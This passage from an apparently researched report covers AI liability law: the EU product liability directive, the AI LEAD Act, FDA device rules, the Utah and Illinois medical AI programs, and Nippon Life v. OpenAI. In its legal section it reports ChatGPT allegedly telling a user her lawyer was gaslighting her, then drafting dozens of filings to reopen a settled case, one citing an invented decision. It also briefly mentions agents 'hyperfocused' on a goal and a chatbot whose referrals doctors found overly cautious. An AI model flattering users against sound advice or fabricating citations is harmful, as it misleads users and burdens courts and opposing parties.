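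### Proof, national laws and an abandoned proposal

The claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link. But once the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or causation if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can rebut either presumption.

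These rules could help a family that has the conversations but not the company's training records or internal tests. They may also give plaintiffs evidence that they could not get in the United States. In the Workday case, a judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protected the company's bias tests. Reed Smith warns that many EU countries do not protect communications with a company's in-house lawyers, so involving those lawyers in safety tests may not keep the results confidential.

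Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. With less than four months left, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished. Another twelve had drafts. Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were the furthest along of these and expected to adopt theirs in the autumn. Seven countries had taken initial steps, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that Northern Ireland must meet the same deadline although it is outside the EU.

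A directive generally does not give one private party a direct claim against another until national law implements it, so a person injured in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on the older rules. National wording may also differ after the deadline. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed conditions for presuming a defect that are easier to meet than the directive's "excessive difficulties". Courts may have to decide whether that is allowed.

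In 2022 the European Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in claims over AI. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Losses that the product directive does not cover, including most mistaken payments and discrimination by software, therefore remain subject to other national and EU rules. Under the new directive, an agent that causes financial harm poses less legal risk than a chatbot that causes psychological injury, even though the agent takes the harmful action itself.

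### One approval under two laws

A human approval step can reduce what an American maker owes under comparative fault. Under Article 13 of the directive, the victim's own fault can reduce the maker's liability to the victim, but a third party's contribution does not.

Suppose an AI system controls the hot water in a block of flats, and a software defect makes it propose a dangerously high temperature. The caretaker approves the change with one click, and the water scalds a tenant, who suffers losses of 100,000 dollars or euros. The court finds the caretaker 70% at fault and the software's maker 30%. The table also shows the outcome if the software had acted without approval, or if the tenant had approved the change and been 70% at fault. The American figures assume a state without joint and several liability.

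| Who approved the change | Maker owes the tenant in the US | Maker owes the tenant under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $100,000 | €100,000 |
| Caretaker | $30,000 | €100,000 |
| Tenant | $30,000, or nothing in many states | €30,000 if the court reduces damages by 70%; possibly nothing |

Many American states reject a claim if the victim was more than half at fault, which is why the figure in the last row is lower. The directive lets courts reduce or refuse compensation when the victim was at fault, but it does not set a percentage.

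The caretaker's click may still save a European maker money. After paying the tenant the full €100,000, the maker can try to recover €70,000 from the caretaker or the building's owner if national law allows it. But the maker has to pay for this second dispute, and the other side may have no money.

This risk can change which design is cheapest. In the earlier comparison of careful and nominal review, nominal review was cheapest for the company because an outside reviewer bore 70% of the fault. If the company must instead pay victims in full and recovers that 70% only half the time, it bears an average of 65% of each loss. Nominal review then costs it $7.00 a task ($0.50 + $6.50), and careful review costs $5.30 ($4.00 + $1.30). Careful review stays cheaper unless the company can recover the reviewer's share in more than about 80% of cases. Legal fees, which these figures omit, would make nominal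 review even less attractive.

Article 13 also gives makers a reason to move the approval step from a professional to the person who might be hurt. The tenant's compensation might be reduced if the tenant clicked to approve, but not if the caretaker did. The tenant is probably the worse reviewer. Courts can limit this shifting of losses by treating careless approval as foreseeable use and assigning the tenant little fault, especially if the screen gave no sign of danger. The maker cannot shift the loss through its terms of service, because the directive bars contracts that limit its liability to the injured person.

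The distinction would also matter in a case like the Soelbergs'. If the mother's estate proved that a defect in ChatGPT contributed to her death, European law would treat her son as a third party, so his crime would not reduce what OpenAI owed. If his own estate sued, OpenAI would argue that he was at fault.

### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would settle much of the American dispute by declaring AI systems to be products. Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* says that the bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and that it was unclear whether the Trump administration would support it. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

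The bill covers software that makes or facilitates "predictions, recommendations, actions, or decisions", so tool-like and agent-like systems would face the same rules. Developers could be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or broken promises about the product, and strictly liable for an unreasonably dangerous defect. An injured person who challenged a design would usually have to show a reasonable alternative, but not if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". A court would presume that a risk was not obvious to a user under 18. Developers could not use their terms of service to waive users' rights under the bill.

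Unlike the European directive, the bill covers financial and reputational harm, so an agent's mistaken purchase or a chatbot's false accusation could lead to a product liability claim. But Congress cannot override the First Amendment by calling something a product. The sponsors state that their rules would not affect expressive speech, so courts would still have to separate a chatbot's design from what it tells people, as Judge Conway had to.

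The bill might also reduce the benefit of nominal review. A business that uses an AI system would normally share a developer's liability only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The caretaker's careless click is neither a modification nor intentional misuse, so the software's maker could not easily use the bill's rule on joint fault to pass 70% of the loss to the building's owner. But the bill has no general rule on comparative fault. A court might apply one from state law, and the maker could then still owe the tenant only $30,000.

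## Medicine: device rules, prescribing and therapy

The AI LEAD Act would bring every AI system under product law. In contrast, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed certain programs that advise doctors from the legal category of medical devices, so companies can sell them without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Programs that act by themselves don't qualify for this exemption, and neither do many that only advise.

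### Four conditions for avoiding device rules

The agency explains its reading of the exemption in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that binds neither the agency nor companies. Clinical decision support includes drug-interaction warnings, reminders and lists of treatment options. A program escapes device regulation only if it meets all four of these conditions:

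1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, a laboratory result or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It is meant to let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, and not rely primarily on the recommendation.

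Small differences in data can decide whether software counts as a medical device. One blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, and software that analyses it is a device.

The fourth condition has the most influence on design. FDA recommends that the maker name the intended users and patients, list the inputs, describe in plain language how it developed and tested the algorithm, and point out missing data for the patient at hand. In one of FDA's examples, a program that ranks depression treatments using published studies is a device because it doesn't supply the full reports or identify the studies that best match the patient. Language models can meet the condition if they give the doctor enough information to review their advice, according to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*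 (2026), the transcript of a town hall in March.

This condition of the federal exemption depends on what the maker intends the software to let doctors do, not on what they do afterwards. If a hospital's doctors accept every suggestion unread, that doesn't turn the program into a device. California's rules on automated decisions, by contrast, depend on whether a reviewer actually analysed the output. The federal guidance discusses automation bias, and the agency may ask a company for usability tests. But a maker could probably meet the condition with well-organised references that few doctors open.

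### What changed in January 2026

The previous guidance, from 2022, interpreted the exemption more narrowly. It excluded all software meant to support time-critical decisions, according to Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions with no clear basis in the statute. The agency issued a revised version on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction.

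The main change concerns software that gives one answer instead of a list. Such a program still fails the third condition, because the FDA treats a specific output as a directive, not a recommendation. But the agency no longer intends to enforce device rules against it if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. The FDA's examples interpret the single-option requirement generously. In one, a program recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, although doctors can often choose among several. A company that relies on this policy is still selling a device, and the FDA could start enforcing the rules again without a new law.

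The new policy changes little for urgent software. The FDA used to count urgency against a program under both the third and fourth conditions, and now counts it only under the fourth. Urgent programs still usually fail that condition because the doctor has no time to review their reasons, and the leniency towards single answers doesn't cover them. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can benefit from the new policy. The same software is a regulated device if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. At the town hall, FDA officials added that not every 24-hour prediction fails, and that use in intensive care does not by itself determine whether a program fails.

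The revision left out software for patients. A program that gives recommendations to patients or their carers is a device, even if it explains the recommendations clearly. FDA refers makers of these programs to older policies, under which it declines to enforce the rules for some low-risk apps.

### One sepsis program in three versions

Suppose a company sells hospitals a program that uses patients' records to help treat sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that can kill within hours.

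In the first version, the program lists antibiotic options each morning for patients who are already recovering. It shows the guideline and the laboratory results behind each option, and a doctor chooses. This version can meet all four conditions. In the second version, the program detects possible sepsis and sounds an alarm. The guidance lists a nearly identical product as a device, because that product gives a specific diagnosis and supports an urgent decision. In the third version, the program orders the antibiotic itself. The guidance has no example of an automatic order, but under its reasoning this version is also a device, because the software replaces the doctor's judgment and nobody reviews the basis for the order before the software places it.

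A company taking the device route can file a 510(k) submission if its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. De Novo requests are for new types of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval is for the riskiest devices. The fees below are the FDA's standard rates for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. The times are its review goals, which exclude days the company spends answering the FDA's questions.

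| Version | Who takes the last step | Status | Likely route | Fee | Review goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists options with reasons | Doctor | Not a device | None | $0 | None |
| Sounds an urgent alarm | Doctor or nurse | Device | 510(k) | $26,067 | 90 days |
| Orders the drug | Software | Device | De Novo | $173,782 | 150 days |
| Orders the drug, if the FDA considers it high-risk | Software | Device | Premarket approval | $579,272 | 180 days, or 320 with an advisory panel |

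The alarm can probably use the cheaper 510(k) route because the FDA authorised a sepsis program, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, through a De Novo request in 2024. Companies also pay $11,423 a year to register. These fees are small for a firm that sells to hospitals, and clinical studies usually cost much more.

The alarm is tool-like, but it falls outside the federal exemption, as the automatic order does. The exemption therefore favours non-urgent advice over urgent advice at least as much as it favours tools over agents. A company could avoid the regulation that applies to the alarm by displaying a risk score in the patient's chart and stating that it is unsuitable for urgent decisions. It is doubtful that this would make patients safer, because someone would have to notice the score.

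Evidence on sepsis alarms supports both regulating them and making them available. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) tested a model that the records company Epic had supplied to hundreds of hospitals without FDA clearance. At the University of Michigan's hospital, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases, yet it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis. Epic later revised the model. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied a different alarm at five hospitals and found that sepsis patients were 3.3 percentage points less likely to die if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. They did not assign patients at random, so part of the difference may reflect how busy the wards were.

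Device law allows software to treat patients. The FDA has authorised several systems that read a glucose monitor and automatically adjust a diabetic's insulin pump. A doctor prescribes the system, but nobody approves each dose. The makers of these systems had to produce evidence of safety that isn't required for software that only lists treatment options for a doctor.

### Who pays for bad advice

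A doctor is negligent if their care falls below what a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would provide. Courts apply this standard to the doctor's decision wherever the idea came from. If a doctor picks a harmful antibiotic from a program's list of suggestions, the patient can sue the doctor, and a hospital that employs the doctor will usually be vicariously liable for any negligence.

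The patient can also sue the software company, because exemption from device rules does not give it immunity. But the reasons the company supplies to meet the FDA's fourth condition help it shift blame to the doctor, who had time to weigh them. If the software is regulated as a device, federal law blocks many state lawsuits when it has premarket approval, but generally not when the FDA cleared it through a 510(k).

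Doctors also have to consider how a jury will see a disagreement with the software. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment in which 2,000 American adults read about a patient harmed after a doctor chose a drug dose. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had either followed or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended the standard dose, participants judged the doctor more favourably for following the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended an unusual dose, they showed no similar preference for a doctor who rejected the advice.

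Bernstein and colleagues (2025) found a stronger effect in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. Participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When no AI was involved, 56% sided with the patient. The share was 50% if an AI had missed the bleed too, and 73% if the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. Participants were more lenient toward the radiologist when they learned how often the AI raised false alarms.

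These were short written cases without a trial or jury deliberation, so the percentages are a poor guide to real verdicts. The direction of the effect matters more than its size. A doctor who wrongly overrules the software leaves a record that a plaintiff can use, while correct overrulings never reach a court. That gives doctors a reason to follow the software or order another test, even though the exemption assumes they will rely on their own judgment. Hospitals could reduce this pressure by recording the software's false-alarm rate next to each alert.

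### Illinois keeps the therapist in charge

State licensing law adds a separate limit on who may treat patients. Hooper Lundy, a health care law firm, describes Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, as one of the first laws to explicitly prohibit the use of AI in therapeutic decision-making. The act allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy or advertise it to the public. They may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and notes, and to draft treatment plans that they then review and approve. They may not let AI make therapeutic decisions by itself or communicate therapeutically with clients. The state can fine violators up to $10,000.

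The ban on therapeutic communication by AI is stricter than an approval requirement. A therapist who reads every message before a chatbot sends it would satisfy most laws that depend on human review but still risk violating the ban. The software can therefore be a tool for the therapist but not for the patient.

The law has changed what some companies offer. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that Slingshot AI had blocked its therapy app, Ash, in Illinois. Earkick kept its app available but changed its description from "empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care". The act exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, and it may not cover general chatbots such as ChatGPT either, although people confide in all these products in much the same way. A company can therefore avoid the licensing rule by changing only the label, which leaves users with the same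 risks.

Supporters of AI therapy can point to a trial of Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth College. Heinz and colleagues (2025) assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders to use the chatbot for four weeks or join a waiting list, and the users' symptoms improved more. But the researchers monitored the conversations for safety, and comparing a chatbot with a waiting list doesn't show that it works as well as a therapist. For someone who can't find a therapist, the waiting list may be the more realistic comparison, and Illinois gives that person no lawful access to a chatbot that openly offers therapy.

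### Utah lets software renew prescriptions

Utah has used its power over licensing to let AI renew prescriptions. The state announced the program on 6 January 2026, and *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) calls it the first state-approved program to let AI legally participate in prescription renewal decisions. Doctronic, a telehealth company, runs a chatbot that renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days.

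The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 for 12 months. A renewal works as follows:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle.
2. The software matches the name and dose, then checks a national pharmacy database for a newer prescription.
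3. It asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs, recent illness and whether the patient has had the necessary laboratory tests.
4. It approves the renewal or refers the case to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

The software is not allowed to start a treatment, change a dose or renew controlled substances. Its list of about 190 drugs includes allergy pills and contraceptives, but also antidepressants, the blood thinner apixaban and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

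Doctors' involvement decreases over three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor must approve each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision afterwards. After that, they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will sample only 10% of cases in the second phase, so the plan may have changed. The product therefore starts as a tool and becomes an agent, even if the model stays the same.

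Utah waived the licensing rules but kept patients' right to sue. The state agreed not to pursue Doctronic for unlicensed practice as long as the company follows the agreement. It also agreed not to discipline a doctor who is only the "named prescriber" on a renewal and never deals with the patient. In the last phase, that doctor could be named on thousands of prescriptions without having read them. Because injured patients can still sue, the doctor might take part of the blame, much as Elish's moral crumple zone predicts. Politico reported in January 2026 that Doctronic had obtained malpractice insurance covering the AI itself, which would at least give patients an insurer to collect from.

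Politico also reported a price of $4 per renewal, which explains why the last phase matters to the company. If a doctor costs $150 an hour (an invented figure) and spends two minutes on each case, review costs $5 per renewal, more than the price. Checking only one renewal in ten lowers the average to 50 cents. At that rate, Doctronic could make money on renewals alone only by giving up most of the protection that a reviewing doctor provides.

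### The FDA's silence

Doctronic's chatbot deals directly with patients, so it doesn't fit the federal exemption for software that advises professionals. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, concludes that the chatbot meets the definition of a device in the FDA's guidance. The advocacy group Public Citizen quotes a *New England Journal of Medicine* article that largely agrees. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), Doctronic's executives regard the service as the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not tell reporters whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

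Utah cannot waive federal law, and the agreement leaves it in force. But KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene. For now, a sepsis alarm that a nurse must act on appears to face more federal scrutiny than a chatbot designed to renew a heart drug prescription on its own.

### Early results

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone might exploit by manipulating the chatbot, but the office thought its safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

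Fierce Healthcare gives results for the first five months, when doctors still had to approve every renewal. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second doctor reviewed the cases where the first wanted more information, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the recommendations. Doctors considered 31% of the software's referrals overly cautious. At these rates, 1,000 requests would produce 720 recommendations to renew, about 22 of which neither doctor would approve, and about 87 referrals that doctors would consider overly cautious.

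Doctronic's own doctors made these judgments after seeing the AI's view, and hiring experiments show how easily a recommendation can sway a reviewer. The state has begun an independent review. The trial is also small for measuring rare harm. Even if none of the first 250 patients suffered a serious injury, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%, by the statistical rule of three. Since doctors could stop a bad renewal during this phase, a clean record would be stronger evidence of how safe the software and doctors are together than of how safe the software is alone.

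Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz says the company can "tune the system" to make fewer overly cautious referrals and approve more renewals. That would save patients time, but it would also change the software whose safety the first phase was supposed to test.

### Doctors' objections and the case for access

Eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend the program immediately. They had learned of it only after it was running. The board wrote that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was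 still approving every renewal. This answer covers only the first phase, and the board was mainly concerned about the later ones.

The American College of Physicians (ACP) objects to any renewal that a doctor doesn't review at the time. It also says that high agreement between the AI and doctors does not by itself show that the software is safe to use independently. Public Citizen doubts that the review helps much, because it expects clinicians to approve what the software recommends. If Public Citizen is right, the first phase offers less protection than the state assumes, and moving to the second phase removes less protection than it appears to.

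A more specific problem is the information the software lacks. A patient taking a blood pressure drug may need a kidney function test, and the agreement has the chatbot ask whether the patient has had such tests, but the patient may remember the test and not the result. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May considers whether to require access to records from the patient's regular provider, and compares the software's information with what clinicians usually have when they renew prescriptions.

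That comparison is important because Doctronic says clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. Its proposal also notes that all but five Utah counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county. Medical Economics (2026) cites a projected national shortage of up to 86,000 physicians by 2036 and an average wait of about 26 days for a new patient in major cities. Someone who runs out of a blood thinner during such a wait could have a stroke, so even an imperfect renewal may be safer for that patient than none.

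The argument that the chatbot improves access is weaker for patients whose only obstacle is paperwork. A footnote in Doctronic's proposal cites an American Medical Association article on how doctors could save two hours a day by writing refills for a year at a time. Longer prescriptions would prevent many of the same delays without new software, but patients would miss the questions about side effects that the chatbot asks at each renewal.

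Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services, ABC News reports. Depending on the terms, a regulator could then suspend a program as it can suspend a doctor. Utah's medical board only advises the state on the Doctronic trial, so it could only ask for a suspension.

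## Nippon Life v. OpenAI: licensing rules for legal work

Doctronic got Utah's agreement before its chatbot renewed any prescriptions. OpenAI offers ChatGPT to the public without comparable permission to do legal work, and people ask it about their lawsuits. On 4 March 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago for practising law without a licence, among other things. ChatGPT was tool-like in this case, since it wrote court papers and a user filed them.

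### A settled claim and nearly 90 filings

Graciela Dela Torre received disability benefits for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow until Nippon Life stopped paying in November 2021. She sued, and in January 2024 she settled, gave up all further claims and agreed to a permanent dismissal. A year later she wanted to reopen the case, but her lawyer told her she couldn't.

In its complaint, Nippon Life (2026) alleges that Dela Torre uploaded the lawyer's reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and that ChatGPT answered that he was. She fired her lawyers, and ChatGPT drafted a motion under Rule 60(b), the federal rule for reopening a finished case. This was the right procedure, but the judge denied the motion in February 2025, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit".

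Dela Torre then added Nippon Life to a second lawsuit. The complaint lists close to 90 filings in the two cases, all allegedly drafted with ChatGPT, including a demand for proof of an injury that had delayed the insurer's lawyer. One filing cited a 2013 South Carolina decision, *Carr v. Gateway*, that does not exist. (The Illinois Supreme Court decided a case of that name about arbitration in 2011, so ChatGPT may have garbled a real one.)

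Nippon Life wants $300,000 for its legal costs, $10 million in punitive damages, and an injunction that would stop OpenAI from helping Dela Torre and from practising law in Illinois. Nippon Life's costs come to about $3,400 per filing, while each new filing cost Dela Torre very little. The punitive claim is 33 times the compensation. The US Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten times compensation or more will be constitutional, so Nippon Life is unlikely to collect the full $10 million even if it wins. The injunction could matter more, because OpenAI might have to make ChatGPT refuse many legal questions from anyone in Illinois.

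As National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026) points out, the insurer did not sue Dela Torre.

### Whose tool?

OpenAI asked the court in May to dismiss the suit. It argued that Nippon Life should direct its complaint at people who misuse ChatGPT, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026). RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* quotes the motion as calling ChatGPT "a helpful tool and research aid" that Dela Torre was entitled to use to represent herself. OpenAI added that ChatGPT "neither has nor uses any degree of legal knowledge or skill". This wording directly denies the definition of legal practice that Illinois courts have long used, which is work that requires "any degree of legal knowledge or skill". Without that context, it would be an odd claim about a program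 that passed the bar exam.

The other two claims are that OpenAI interfered with the settlement contract and helped Dela Torre abuse the court process. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT predicts likely words and so cannot have the knowledge or intent that these claims require. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, thinks OpenAI is inconsistent in praising ChatGPT's help with whole legal briefs while denying that it can give legal advice.

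Nippon Life answered that the defendant is OpenAI, which "is responsible for that tool". It argued that OpenAI showed its intent by how it trained the model, and that it knew about Dela Torre's chats because it monitors conversations. It also cited OpenAI's description of its agents in the Hugging Face incident as "hyperfocused" on a goal.

The tool argument works well against the claim that ChatGPT itself practised law or wanted anything, and agency law also treats programs as instruments. But an instrument can belong to its maker as well as its user, so OpenAI still has to explain why ChatGPT was Dela Torre's instrument alone. The Hugging Face evidence is of limited help to Nippon Life. OpenAI's two descriptions are compatible, because a system can predict words and also pursue a goal persistently, and the fact that agents pursued a goal in a test doesn't show that ChatGPT meant to break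 up a settlement.

Knowledge is probably the weakest part of the interference claim. In *Quoine*, Singapore's highest court looked to the programmers when it asked who had known about a trading mistake. OpenAI's engineers cannot have known about this settlement when they trained the model, and an automated abuse filter doesn't normally alert an employee to a user's contract either. The licensing claim avoids this problem because practising law without a licence doesn't depend on knowing that a settlement exists.

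Kalish explains that Illinois has two statutes on the unlicensed practice of law. The 1917 statute forbids corporations to provide legal services, but Nippon Life relied only on the older Attorney Act, which was written for unlicensed individuals. The judge could therefore dismiss the claim on that ground and leave the larger question open. The motion to dismiss was still pending when Kalish wrote on 9 October, and no ruling had been reported by early December.

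### When information becomes advice

Every US state restricts the practice of law to licensed lawyers. People may represent themselves, but that right does not extend to anyone who helps them. Kalish notes that a friend who had counselled Dela Torre as ChatGPT did would clearly have broken the law, while a library that lent her a book on civil procedure would not have. The difference is usually that the book gives every reader the same *legal information*, while the friend gives *legal advice* about one person's situation.

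Publishers and software companies have tested that line for decades. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) recounts how Norman Dacey, a non-lawyer, was convicted in 1967 for publishing a bestseller on estate planning, and how a higher court overturned the conviction on free-speech grounds. The court also reasoned that practicing law means advising a particular person in a particular situation.

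The bankruptcy case *In re Reynoso* (2007) is the closest precedent for ChatGPT. A man paid for access to a website whose software produced his bankruptcy papers from his answers to its questions. The software determined which property he could claim to keep and supplied the legal citations for those claims. The company had advertised it as an expert system that knew the law. The Ninth Circuit held that the company had practised law without a licence, though it limited the ruling to those facts.

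| Product | What it did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dacey's book, New York, 1967 | Gave all readers the same text and forms | Lawful |
| Bankruptcy website, Ninth Circuit, 2007 | Chose legal exemptions for the customer | Unlicensed practice |
| LegalZoom, Missouri, 2011 | Turned customers' answers into documents, which staff checked | Judge let the claim go to trial; settled |
| LegalZoom, South Carolina, 2014 | Filled in forms with customers' own answers | Lawful |
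| ChatGPT, Illinois | Wrote arguments for one user's dispute | Undecided |

ChatGPT did more for Dela Torre than the bankruptcy website did for its customer. In *GPT, Esquire*, Pierga (2026) applies the test from *Togstad*, a Minnesota case, under which a lawyer takes on a client by giving advice that a reasonable person would rely on. Pierga thinks a human who gave Dela Torre the same personal assessment and drafts would probably have been practising law. OpenAI can reply that it never advertised ChatGPT as a lawyer in the way the bankruptcy company advertised its program, and that users agree not to treat ChatGPT's output as professional advice.

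Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*, by the technology lawyer Eran Kahana, argues that the licensing claim is the wrong one to bring. Kahana would treat ChatGPT as a defectively designed product, because OpenAI could have built it to refuse to give tailored legal conclusions. On that theory, the court would not have to decide whether software can practise law, and a disclaimer would be a poor defence. Kahana also says that OpenAI's marketing of the bar exam result invited people to rely on ChatGPT. That may be right, but the complaint mentions the result only to point out that ChatGPT has no licence, so Nippon Life would have to plead and prove that the marketing invited reliance.

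The proposed refusals would also hurt users with good cases, such as a tenant who needs to know whether a landlord's notice is valid. OpenAI could prevent some of the harm with less burden on users by having ChatGPT look up each case it cites in a legal database, which would probably have caught *Carr v. Gateway*. But a citation check would not have stopped Dela Torre from filing dozens of motions with real citations.

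### DoNotPay and the robot lawyer

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, avoided the question of what counts as legal practice when it acted against DoNotPay in September 2024. DoNotPay began by helping drivers contest parking tickets and later sold subscriptions to what it called the world's first robot lawyer. In January 2023 its founder, Joshua Browder, planned to have the software feed lines to a defendant through an earpiece in traffic court. He dropped the plan, saying state bar officials had threatened him with prosecution.

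The FTC's case against DoNotPay was about advertising. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal documents. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It may no longer advertise that the service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

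The settlement allowed DoNotPay to keep generating legal documents. The easiest response for a company in its position is to drop the advertising claim and keep the product, as Earkick did in Illinois when it stopped calling its chatbot a counsellor. More modest advertising has some value because customers with lower expectations may check the output more carefully, but Dela Torre did not need an advertisement to trust ChatGPT over her own lawyer.

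### The same model for lawyers

If a law firm had used the same model to draft the same motion, there would be no licensing claim, because a licensed lawyer would have adopted the work. According to Pierga's summary, the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) requires lawyers to review AI output carefully before relying on it. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October, include a guideline on verifying AI-assisted work.

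A lawyer who fails to catch an AI tool's mistake is held responsible for it. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a California lawyer from an insurance case in Massachusetts over fictitious citations and ordered the lawyer to pay the other side up to $10,000. A client harmed by such a mistake can sue the lawyer for malpractice, which many lawyers are insured against. The developer can be sued too, but it can argue that the lawyer was a trained professional with a duty to catch the mistake.

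Courts also punish people who represent themselves. Pierga reports penalties of $10,000 in Missouri and $2,900 in Michigan for citing invented cases, although the federal appeals court in Chicago declined to penalise one such litigant in January 2026. But someone who cannot afford a lawyer may be unable to pay a large penalty and has no malpractice insurer, so the opponent has a reason to look for a richer defendant. This may be why Nippon Life sued OpenAI.

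Confidentiality is another reason to sell to lawyers. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that a defendant's documents from the consumer version of Anthropic's Claude were not protected from prosecutors, partly because, Kahana explains, no lawyer had directed him to use it. A judge in Michigan ruled the opposite way the same day for a woman who represented herself, so consumer users' documents are sometimes protected, but these users can be less certain of it.

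The lawyers' version is safer in at least one respect. Dela Torre's lawyer told her correctly that the case was over, and presumably would have refused to file 90 papers about it. But review can be nominal in law firms too, as the fictitious citations show, and it costs money. If a lawyer who charges $300 an hour (an invented figure) spends 30 minutes checking a motion, the client pays $150 for a check that ordinary ChatGPT users don't get. Selling only to lawyers would give a developer the design that is easiest to defend, but many people with legal problems could not afford to use it.

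### What OpenAI forbids its users to do

OpenAI has kept selling to everyone and relied on its terms of use. From 29 October 2025, its policy prohibited using its services for "tailored advice that requires a license", including legal and medical advice, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. Bloomberg Government found that ChatGPT still produced legal advice and draft contracts, although some lawyers had celebrated the policy as a ban on legal advice. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health AI work, said ChatGPT's behaviour had not changed. When FindLaw asked for a contract between a writer and an agent, ChatGPT wrote one and recommended consulting a lawyer.

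The same restrictions also appear in archived screenshots from March 2025, according to PPC Land's *Reports of ChatGPT financial advice ban prove unfounded*. This contradicts Nippon Life's allegation that OpenAI's terms allowed such uses until October 2025. Nippon Life treats the failure to prohibit them sooner as evidence that OpenAI was complicit. Dela Torre started using ChatGPT for her case in January 2025, so the policy in force that month would matter more than the March or October version.

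Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* interprets the October 2025 revision as an attempt to limit liability. The revision may also discourage claims by users. Bloomberg Government quotes one lawyer who says malpractice claims require some kind of agreement to give legal advice, and another who thinks OpenAI could countersue a user for breaking its terms. Neither point applies to Nippon Life, which never agreed to the terms.

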